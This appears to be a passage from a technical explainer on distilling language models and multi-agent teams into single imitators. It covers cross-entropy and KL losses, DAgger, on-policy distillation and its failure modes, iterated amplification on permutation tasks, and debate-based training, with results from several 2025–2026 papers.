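A developer copies a team in much the same way as a single model. In both cases, the developer chooses inputs, runs the slow system on them, discards the bad outputs, trains the imitator on the rest and tests the result.

### From inputs to a tested imitator

The inputs should resemble the ones the imitator will face, so the refund shop's log of real requests is a good start. They also have to suit the model that will learn from them. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training two small models on the same billion tokens of mathematical text. Llama-3.2-3B improved on two maths tests, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base got substantially worse on both. The text was a general collection rather than one teacher's answers, but I expect the value of a teacher's answers also depends on the model being trained.

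The developer then runs the slow system on each input and stores its output. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities, so many imitators learn only from the slow system's text.

Filtering is easiest when the right answers are known. In *Learning from Evolving Errors*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write solutions to about 17,000 maths problems and kept the 15,650 whose solution reached the known answer. This kind of check lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and it can also let through examples that pass on the teacher's unwanted traits.

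Keeping only correct solutions also makes the training data easier. Suppose half the problems are hard, and the teacher solves 40% of those and 95% of the others. With one attempt per problem, hard problems make up only 30% of the solutions kept. If the teacher makes four attempts at each problem and the developer keeps one correct solution to each problem it solves, the share rises to about 47%. The refund shop has no answer key, so it would have to filter on weaker evidence, such as whether an analysis quotes the delivery record accurately.

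The last step is to score the imitator on new inputs, because its resemblance to the teacher is a poor measure of its performance. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter imitator. Both made 14 attempts at each of 60 problems from AIME, a hard American maths contest. About 30% of one model's answers would have to change length to match the other's, and the two used words such as "wait" and "thus" at very different rates. But their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

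### What the loss rewards

Let $x$ be an input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the teacher's output. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the imitator, whose parameters are $\theta$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy on the sampled output:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token that the imitator gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.61. Training on this loss is called supervised fine-tuning. It works for whole traces and for answer-only distillation, where the output may be a single token.

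If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, $\pi_T$, the loss can compare the two distributions directly. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are equal and can be taken in either direction:

$$D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

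Here $v$ ranges over the possible outputs. The first is the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's outputs, and the second is the reverse divergence, which averages over the imitator's. On average, cross-entropy on the teacher's samples equals the forward divergence plus a constant that training can't change.

The direction makes no difference if the imitator can match the teacher exactly, but it matters a lot if it can't. Suppose the shop's slow system has two good plans for a damaged parcel and uses them equally often. It either asks for a photograph and decides from that, or calls the courier and decides from the courier's report. The imitator is too limited to make its second step depend on its first, so it can reliably carry out only one of the plans. If it tries to keep both, it will mix them up half the time, for example by calling the courier and then trying to judge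 a photograph it never asked for.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 49.5% to each of the two good plans and 0.5% to each of the two muddled plans. One possible imitator picks an option at random at each step. Another picks the photograph option 99% of the time at each step.

| Imitator | Carries out a good plan | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes both plans | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
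| Keeps to the photograph | 98% | 3.87 | 0.68 |

The forward divergence favours the muddled imitator, because it heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something the teacher does half the time. The reverse divergence penalises actions the teacher would hardly ever take, so it favours the imitator with one good plan. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) calls this "mode seeking". However, this imitator loses the courier plan, which the shop will need when a customer can't take photographs.

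An imitator trained on the reverse divergence learns from its own outputs, so it learns little about actions it never tries. Developers therefore often start with supervised fine-tuning, which can make the imitator more likely to produce the teacher's usual outputs, and switch to the reverse divergence later.

### Learning to write the teacher's reasoning

The best-known example of trace distillation comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and also trained smaller models to write reasoning like R1's. According to Thinking Machines Lab, two models from the Qwen2.5 family were trained on R1's outputs for 800,000 prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the 14-billion-parameter model solved 69.7%. Both still write out long reasoning before they answer.

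More examples help, but each additional one helps less. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning that another model, QwQ-32B, wrote for 400,000 prompts, and the trained model scored 60% on the same test. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, which implies a gain of roughly 4 points per doubling. Nobody ran that experiment, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing.

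Very small imitators may do better with simpler examples. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One comparison set long reasoning, with its doubts and second thoughts, against concise solutions from a model of similar size. Another set solutions from a model with 72 billion parameters against solutions from one with 3 billion. The average scores over five maths tests for the Qwen2.5 models were:

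| Imitator's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Llama models showed a similar pattern, with long reasoning helping at 8 billion parameters and above. Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning or large teachers, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with the large teacher. Replacing a fifth of the short solutions with long ones worked better than using either kind alone, raising the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 45.9.

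Size may not fully explain the gap. It was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, which suggests that some small models fail to follow long reasoning because they don't know the subject well enough. The amount of data probably matters too. In the 2025 experiment, the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved only one of the 30 AIME problems after training on long reasoning. DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter imitator of R1, which Zhang and colleagues used as a starting point, averaged 25% on two years of AIME problems. The comparison is imperfect because the two imitators began from different models, but it makes me doubt that 3 billion parameters is a fixed limit.

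*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still reports the gap and recommends choosing a teacher that suits the student rather than the strongest one available.

### Why small errors grow

Supervised fine-tuning teaches an imitator to continue from the teacher's steps, but in use the imitator has to continue from its own. Suppose the refund model holds a conversation instead of making one decision. If it asks for an order number the customer has already given, the customer may reply angrily and give no useful information. The slow system never made that mistake, so the log contains no examples of how to recover from it.

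Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in situations the teacher would reach. In the worst case, one error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and it would spoil $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

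$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $T^2\varepsilon$. With one error in 10,000 steps, an imitator that never recovers gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and about 48 in a task of 1,000. One that recovers immediately gets 0.01 and 0.1 wrong.

The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, trains the imitator to recover from its own mistakes. The developer first trains the imitator on the teacher's examples, then lets it act and records the situations it gets into. The teacher shows what it would have done in each one. The developer adds these corrections to the data, trains the imitator again on everything and repeats the cycle. In the refund example, the slow system would have to show how it would answer the angry customer.

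According to Zhang and colleagues, this can reduce the error to order $\mu T\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ measures how much harm one wrong step does if the teacher acts from then on. When $\mu$ is small, the error grows only in proportion to $T$. But some mistakes can't be undone. If the imitator has already paid a false claim, even the best teacher may not get the money back, and the bound is then no better than before.

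Later work has weakened the case for interactive correction. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that, when training uses the cross-entropy loss and the imitator can represent the teacher's policy exactly, methods like DAgger need no fewer examples in the worst case than plain imitation of the teacher's responses. Roughly, this is because cross-entropy adds up over all the tokens, so minimising it brings the probabilities of whole responses close to the teacher's. If, for every set of responses, the imitator's chance of producing one of them is within 2 percentage points of the teacher's, its success rate is also within 2 points, however long the responses are.

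Zhang and colleagues tested this on language models. They improved a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and then trained the original version to imitate the improved one. The two had the same architecture, so the imitator was capable of representing its teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs matched the teacher on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of maths problems. On-policy distillation, in which the imitator makes its own attempts and the teacher scores them, was neither more accurate nor faster. Supervised fine-tuning fell well short when the examples came from a source the imitator could not represent, such as a far larger model.

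They argue that this mismatch explains much of the benefit of interactive correction, even for single-step tasks. Suppose a strong teacher solves a problem by a clever shortcut 99% of the time and by a long, plain method 1% of the time, and a weak imitator can learn only the plain method. Of 10,000 teacher solutions, the imitator can use about 100. If it makes its own attempts instead, it can try the plain method as often as needed and learn from the teacher's scores which versions are sound.

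This works only if the teacher tends to prefer the more correct of the answers the imitator can give. Zhang and colleagues give a geometric example. Each answer is a point $(a, b)$, which is correct when $b$ is zero or more, and the teacher's answers are scattered around $(-2, 2)$. One imitator can centre its answers only where $a = 0$. The closest it can get to the teacher is $(0, 2)$, where about 98% of its answers are correct. Another can centre its answers only where $a = b$. The closest it can get is $(0, 0)$, where only half its answers are correct. Both match the teacher as well as they can, but the second does worse because matching the teacher's $a$, which doesn't affect correctness, lowers its $b$ from 2 to 0.

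The experiments covered small models and problems with definite answers. They don't show that ordinary imitation is enough for an agent that uses tools or deals with customers, where one bad step can change what the agent sees next.

### Scoring the imitator's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's main idea to language models, though the teacher scores the imitator's tokens and doesn't have to write corrections. In its most common form, it works as follows:

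1. The imitator writes its own attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. Each token receives the score $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$, which is positive when the teacher found it more likely than the imitator did.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.
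5. The updated imitator writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If the imitator gave a token 60% and the teacher would have given it 10%, the score is −1.79. If the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is +0.41. Averaged over the imitator's attempts, these scores are the reverse divergence with the sign changed, so the training loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

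The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ means an average over attempts written by the imitator. Scoring only the token the imitator sampled takes little compute but gives a noisy signal. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives, which compare the models' probabilities either for every possible token or for a short list of the tokens the imitator rates most probable. The direction of the divergence can be chosen separately from which model writes the attempts. For example, Li, He and colleagues use the forward divergence on the imitator's own attempts.

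Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it usually gives each one a single score for the final answer. The teacher scores every token, and it can do so in one pass because the text already exists. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the problem is to work out how many ice cubes are left some time after they are put in a hot frying pan. The imitator treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens where the reasoning first went wrong. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

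The Qwen team's results, as Thinking Machines Lab reports them, show how much this can save:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Hours of graphics-processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own version, Thinking Machines Lab started from the model that had reached 60% and brought it to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. It estimates that this took a ninth of the computation that further supervised fine-tuning would have needed, or a thirtieth if you count the computation for generating the teacher's examples. The comparison relies on the untested estimate of 2 million prompts, and the company sells a service for this kind of training.

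In another experiment, the company improved a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model in fewer than 10 steps. This saves training only if the teacher already exists. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that supervised fine-tuning would have worked just as well here, since the teacher and the imitator were versions of the same model.

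The teacher doesn't have to be better than the imitator at everything. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat, its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, while the company score rose further to 41%.

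### When the teacher's feedback doesn't help

A teacher model that scores higher than its student may still have nothing new to teach it. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher. The smaller model fell to about its level before reinforcement learning, and the same thing happened when its own earlier version was the teacher. Both teachers came from the same family and had not had the extra training, so their token-by-token predictions were nearly the same, and imitating them erased what the smaller model had learned.

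Extra training can make a teacher more useful. Zhang and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter imitator of R1 that averaged 25% on AIME. Distilling a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family into it raised its average to 27.1%, and distilling a version of that teacher with further reinforcement learning raised it to 32.8%.

The teacher and the imitator also need to reason in similar ways. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how far the two models' most likely next tokens overlapped. In successful training the overlap rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. When the imitator was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained by reinforcement learning worked better than another teacher with similar scores, apparently because its predictions overlapped more with the imitator's at the start. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried several teachers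 with the same imitator, and the strongest one, also a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, failed. A teacher's training method is evidently not enough to predict whether it will suit an imitator. Li, Zuo and colleagues got some failing pairs to work by adding supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs before on-policy distillation.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists cases where the teacher and the imitator divide text into tokens differently, so the teacher's probabilities don't line up with the imitator's tokens.

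Training can also go wrong while the loss looks normal. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained imitators only on contest problems they were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight combinations of model and method, even though the imitators' probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the imitators were not failing most of the problems. One possible explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is that once an attempt has gone wrong, the teacher scores how well it continues the mistake. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports a different problem, in which the loss stops falling while the imitator is still far from its teacher.

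The teacher's scores don't reliably show which attempts are wrong. *DiffGate* (2026) found that a teacher and its imitator disagreed by almost the same amount on right and wrong maths solutions. For programs, they disagreed more on a wrong attempt than on a right one only about 60% of the time, and the largest disagreements were often over ordinary words. But Li, Zuo and colleagues found that teachers' scores were related to correctness overall, even for teachers that failed to improve their imitators, so the scores' reliability probably varies with the models.

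Checking final answers can help decide when to use the teacher's scores. *DiffGate* uses the teacher only on failed attempts. A model can fail one attempt at a problem it often solves, and it then has a better chance of learning from the correction, so this method may avoid what hurt Yang and colleagues' imitators. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's score only when it agrees with the answer check. Otherwise the training could reinforce a mistake the teacher would also make, or remove a correct method the teacher wouldn't have used.

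The teacher can even encourage an obvious fault. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into one with 4 billion and measured average accuracy on three maths tests. The imitator scored 21.7% before training, 33.1% after ordinary distillation on fixed examples and only 25.8% after on-policy distillation. It often kept writing after it had given its final answer. A teacher given a page of repetition may well predict more repetition, so its scores do little to stop the imitator from repeating itself. With a separate loss that rewarded stopping at the right place, on-policy distillation reached 38.9%. The paper lists no result for ordinary distillation with the same addition. The teacher scored 64.6%, so most of the gap remained.

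*Pass the Baton* (2026) notes that long attempts are difficult because the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable as the imitator's text drifts from anything the teacher would write. Tools make the drift more sudden. If the imitator calls a search tool with the wrong query, the result goes into its record, and everything afterwards builds on it. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that after such errors, disagreement between teacher and imitator rose sharply and the teacher's predictions became less certain.

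Their remedy gives less weight to the teacher's scores at steps where the disagreement has grown, and restores the weight if the imitator gets back on track. Average scores on tests of maths, science and programming, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that scored 61.6, were:

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.0 | 25.9 |
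| Reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| SOD | 24.2 | 43.0 |

SOD's training also rewards correct final answers, so the adjusted weights may not account for all of its advantage. Supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples made the smallest model worse, much as long reasoning examples had given disappointing results with small models in 2025. But it improved considerably when a stronger teacher scored the small model's own attempts, so small models' trouble with long examples doesn't mean they can't learn from strong teachers.

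## Turning a team into a single model, and repeating the cycle

Once an imitator has learned from a team of models, copies of it can replace the team's members, and the stronger team can train another imitator. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* writes the cycle as a single repeated step. With $X$ for the current model and $H$ for the coordinator, it is

$$X \leftarrow \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, X)).$$

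Each round trains a new $X$ to give, without help, the answers that $H$ reached with help from copies of the old $X$. The first $X$ answers at random. A commenter on the post worked out that $H$ would ignore it, so the first round only copies what $H$ can do alone.

### Learning without an answer key

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned this cycle into a working training procedure, which runs four processes at once:

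1. $H$ answers a sample of questions. For each one, $H$ asks $X$ a subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and gives a final answer after a fixed number of subquestions.
2. A second network, $H'$, learns from records of these sessions to predict $H$'s subquestions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes over $H$'s role and answers many more questions, again with help from $X$.
4. $X$ learns to go straight from each question to the final answer that $H'$ gave.

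$H'$ saves time for the coordinator, who might be a person. $H'$ has less to learn than $X$ because it only splits questions and combines replies, but it has to keep learning because $X$'s replies change during training.

The fourth process is answer-only distillation. $X$ trains on subquestions too, but only as separate questions with answers of their own.

In this procedure, the coordinator's way of combining replies is the only definition of a good answer. Nothing checks answers against the truth, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games. If the coordinator always left out some consideration, $X$ would learn to leave it out too, and every later round would build on the omission. But because the method doesn't need correct answers, it can train on questions that nobody can grade.

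### Thirteen steps through a permutation

One of the 2018 tasks shows how knowledge builds up. A permutation $\sigma$ sends each item in a set to exactly one item, with no two going to the same place. The question is where an item ends up after $k$ steps, written $\sigma^k(x)$. The coordinator can look up a single step, and it handles longer journeys by halving them:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

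Thirteen steps can therefore be computed as $\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(x)))$. Suppose part of the permutation is the loop 1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 1, and the question is $\sigma^{13}(1)$. The coordinator queries $X$ for $\sigma^6(1)$ and gets 4, because six steps around a loop of five have the same result as one step. It then queries $X$ for $\sigma^6(4)$, gets 2, looks up $\sigma(2)$ and answers 7. $X$ trains on the question and the answer, 7.

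This works only if $X$ can already compute sixth powers, which it learns from a coordinator that relied on $X$'s cubes. The coordinator can find cubes by itself with three lookups. If $X$ learned nothing, the coordinator would have to expand the whole tree, and $\sigma^{13}$ would take 13 lookups, no better than walking the path. With a trained $X$, any power takes two questions and at most one lookup.

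Each level needs two correct replies from the level below, so copying errors accumulate. Suppose $X$ reproduces a fraction $c$ of its training answers at every level, and mistakes never cancel. Its accuracy is then $c$ at the first level, $c \times c^2 = c^3$ at the next, and $c^{2^d-1}$ at level $d$:

| Powers | What the coordinator relies on | Accuracy if $c$ is 99% | Accuracy if $c$ is 99.9% |
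|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Lookups only | 99% | 99.9% |
| 4–7 | $X$'s answers for powers 2–3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8–15 | $X$'s answers for powers 4–7 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 16–31 | $X$'s answers for powers 8–15 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 32–63 | $X$'s answers for powers 16–31 | 73% | 96.9% |

A comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* derives the same exponent by a different argument. If the first model is no help at all and each coordinator consults two copies of the current model, the model after $n$ rounds imitates a group of $2^n-1$ people, each of whom adds another chance for a copying error.

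Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this pattern. $X$ was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on one level than $X$ was on the level below. Every stage of training included questions from all levels, so $X$ kept improving on low powers while it learned high ones, and it could correct early mistakes.

### What the 2018 experiments found

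The permutation task was one of five. In each, $X$ received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about it, while the coordinator saw only the facts it looked up. A hand-written program played the coordinator, and Christiano and colleagues counted how often they had to call it:

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does item $x$ end up after $k$ steps? | 7,000 |
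| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Trees | What is the label of the tree that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the true answers. This ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Iterated amplification was given true answers only to single lookups, but it solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It used about twice as much computation per question, because $H'$ and $X$ had to produce the training answers.

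At one minute each, a person would need 400 hours for 24,000 calls and about 167 years of full-time work for 20 million labels. Iterated amplification also trained on a huge number of examples, but the networks generated them.

Subquestions don't always have to be smaller than the original question. To find the first point on a shortest path, the program sends $X$ that same question. In a tree of copies that never learn, this could go on forever, as it does when Hugh passes his question on unchanged. The program avoids this by sometimes trying a random neighbouring point as a second candidate. It checks that both candidates are neighbours and keeps the one that $X$ rates as closer. Lucky guesses can then enter the training data, and $X$ can repeat them later.

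Two techniques made the experiments practical. $X$ read each set of facts once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster. The sets started with 8 items and grew towards 64 whenever $X$ matched at least 85% of its training answers. Supervised learning also needed this gradual increase to train in a reasonable time.

Christiano and colleagues list other limits besides the open question of whether people can divide real tasks. They expect realistic tasks to need many more calls to the coordinator. A computer can work out the answers to all five tasks, which made the results easy to check, but the method is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check. For many of those tasks, they think $X$ would have to learn from a reward based on the team's judgment instead of imitating the team's answers.

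The training questions must also include everything the coordinator might ask. For permutations, the designers could do this by drawing equally from all five ranges of powers. A refund shop's log contains requests but not questions such as "did the courier record the full weight?", so the shop would have to write and add those.

### Five debaters and one student

Most later work with language models has covered a single cycle, in which a team produces training data for one model. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 120 such experiments. Five copies of a model debated each maths or medical exam question for up to three rounds, and one more call summarised the outcome, making up to 16 calls per question. After discarding solutions whose final answer didn't match the answer key, the researchers had about 2 million solutions to 342,000 questions.

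They trained students in three ways. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning on the team's correct solutions. Another used a separate model to select correct solutions that used different methods, so that the student would learn several. The most elaborate trained a reward model to score individual steps, giving higher scores to those that fitted the team's consensus. The student then wrote several solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning favoured those that scored above the average for that problem.

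On average, the students scored 4.8% higher than the same models before training, and Luo and colleagues describe them as "only slightly worse" than the debating team. The average hides large differences. With a team of Qwen3-32B models as the teacher, the scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, after training on problems from the same collection were:

| Student | Before training | Bare answers | Correct solutions | Varied solutions | Scored steps |
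|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 81.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 63.6% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1% | 56.6% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

Training on bare answers lowered four of the five scores. These answers came from the answer key, but the team's final answers would have been much the same after filtering. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to shallow patterns. A simpler possibility is that the students learned to skip the working they would normally have written out.

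The medical exam gave the opposite result. Training on bare answers from the same exam raised all five students' scores, by 3.4 to 7.8 points. Only two students did better with any of the team's reasoning than with bare answers, and by at most 0.3 points. Gemma scored 57.1% after training on bare answers and at most 50.8% after training on the team's reasoning. Students have less need to work through steps on an exam that mostly tests factual knowledge.

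Much of the improvement in maths may come from using a larger teacher rather than from debate. When the team and the student were all Qwen3-8B models, the best method raised the student's score from 88.17% to 88.42%, about three more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. The other two methods lowered it. The main comparisons don't include students trained on the solutions of a single Qwen3-32B model, which would have isolated the effect of debate.

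Varying the team didn't help much either. With 10 or 20 debaters, the 8-billion-parameter student improved modestly further, but the smallest student sometimes got worse. A team of five different models raised Gemma's score by 1.9 to 2.7 points, far less than the 12 to 15 points it had gained from copies of Qwen3-32B. The size of the reward model made almost no difference in Luo and colleagues' results, yet they conclude that a large reward model matters more than a large student. The larger student averaged 88.52% on maths with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 88.59% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

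A separate language model judged that students trained on scored steps checked their intermediate results more often and reasoned more coherently than the untrained model. AgentArk replaces up to 16 written solutions with one. The student still writes out its reasoning in that solution, although the paper calls its method a way to reason in "one forward pass".

### Consensus as the reward

A team can also provide the training signal when there is no answer key. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) has three agents debate until they agree. If they run out of rounds first, a majority vote decides the answer. The method then trains a single model with reinforcement learning. A solution earns 2 points for matching the team's final answer, 0.5 for using the right format and up to 0.5 for being short.

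Their first debates had hardly improved on single models. In teams of three small Qwen models, 28% of debates included an agent that gave in to another's wrong answer. They changed the instructions so that each agent had to name a possible error in its own answer, criticise two others, and add a new step of reasoning before changing its mind. With these rules, one round produced the following scores on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the school maths test:

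| Model | Alone | Team of three | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

Every student beat the team that had trained it. A student can do this because the team's mistakes are partly random, while its correct answers follow rules that the student can learn from thousands of examples. Unlike the team's members, the student had also practiced this kind of problem, so some of its lead may have little to do with debate. On the easier GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell by 2.4 points, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in the solutions it trained on.

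### Copying only the coordinator

A developer may want a model that runs a team well, instead of one that replaces it. *Recursive Language Models* describes a system in which a coordinator model searches long texts by calling helper models, and it reports a small experiment in training a coordinator. A model with 480 billion parameters made 2,250 attempts at reading tasks. The experimenters dropped the attempts that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. After further filtering, they trained Qwen3-8B on the coordinator's turns.

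They reasoned that helpers receive ordinary requests that most models can already handle, and that the hard part is deciding when to call one. The trained model still calls helpers, so it plays the role that $H'$ had in 2018. Copying only the coordinator requires little data, but every answer still requires as many calls as the coordinator decides to make.

### Where further improvement could come from

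Repeating the cycle helps only if the teacher differs from the student. In on-policy distillation, a teacher that is an exact copy of the student gives every token a score of zero. *The Teacher Is Already Inside* (2026) proves a similar result for looped language models, which run the same layers several times for each token. It instead builds a teacher by exaggerating the difference between the model's early and late loops. This raised the average score on five tests from 61.15 to 63.69 without a reward or a second model. But the paper argues that this teacher must stay frozen, so the method doesn't lead to a cycle in which each student helps build the next teacher.

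A team that votes does differ from its members, but only up to a point. Take a question with two possible answers and a model that is right with probability $p$. A vote of three copies is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. If the next model copies the vote perfectly and three copies of it vote again, the chances change as follows:

| Round | A question the model usually gets right | A question it usually gets wrong |
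|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

The model ends up always giving the answer it originally gave most often. If 70% of questions are of the first kind, its accuracy rises from 54% to 70% and stops there. A vote among very many copies of the original model would have produced the same answers. Real training can do better because learning to answer one question may help with others.

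Reinforcement learning can reach the limit sooner because it rewards the consensus answer every time instead of copying the team's probabilities. That may be why Srivastava and colleagues found that one round brought nearly all the available improvement. When their student rejoined the team for another round of debate and training, models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy. Making the models' outputs less random reduced their drift from the original model by a third and recovered up to 76% of the lost accuracy.

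Dividing questions can improve a model more than voting can. In the permutation task, untrained copies could not find $\sigma^{13}(x)$ by voting, however many of them voted, but each level of halving let the model answer questions about a new range of powers.

### Two rounds of a research team

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried repeated training with a team that divides up its work. Copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, filled every role. For each research task, a coordinator followed a written plan that set out the workers' roles, the order in which to call them and what each had to report back. The model then compared the result with its best earlier attempt and used its own criticism to rewrite the plan.

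Once the model had a good plan, it ran the plan several times and judged the results in pairs. The best runs became training data, with the plan removed from the instructions, so that the next model would learn to organise the work without being told how. That model then began the cycle again, doing the work, judging the results and improving the plans itself.

The training data came from eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. On three further tasks, an outside model compared the trained models' work with the original's, and their win rate rose from 53.9% to 69.9% over the two cycles. Accuracy at judging work rose from 73% to 93%. On four public tests of research skills, the final model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as the original. This ratio can improve through shorter answers as well as better ones.

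It is hard to tell how much the second cycle added, because in another comparison the student from the first cycle already won 68.3% against the original model. A student trained on a single agent's work won 64.0% in the same comparison, despite training on about 1.4 times as many tokens. The team's records therefore seem to be better training material, but a gap of four points on three tasks is small. The students also learned to run teams and work in them, and they still consult helpers when they answer.

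### What repeated training can wear away

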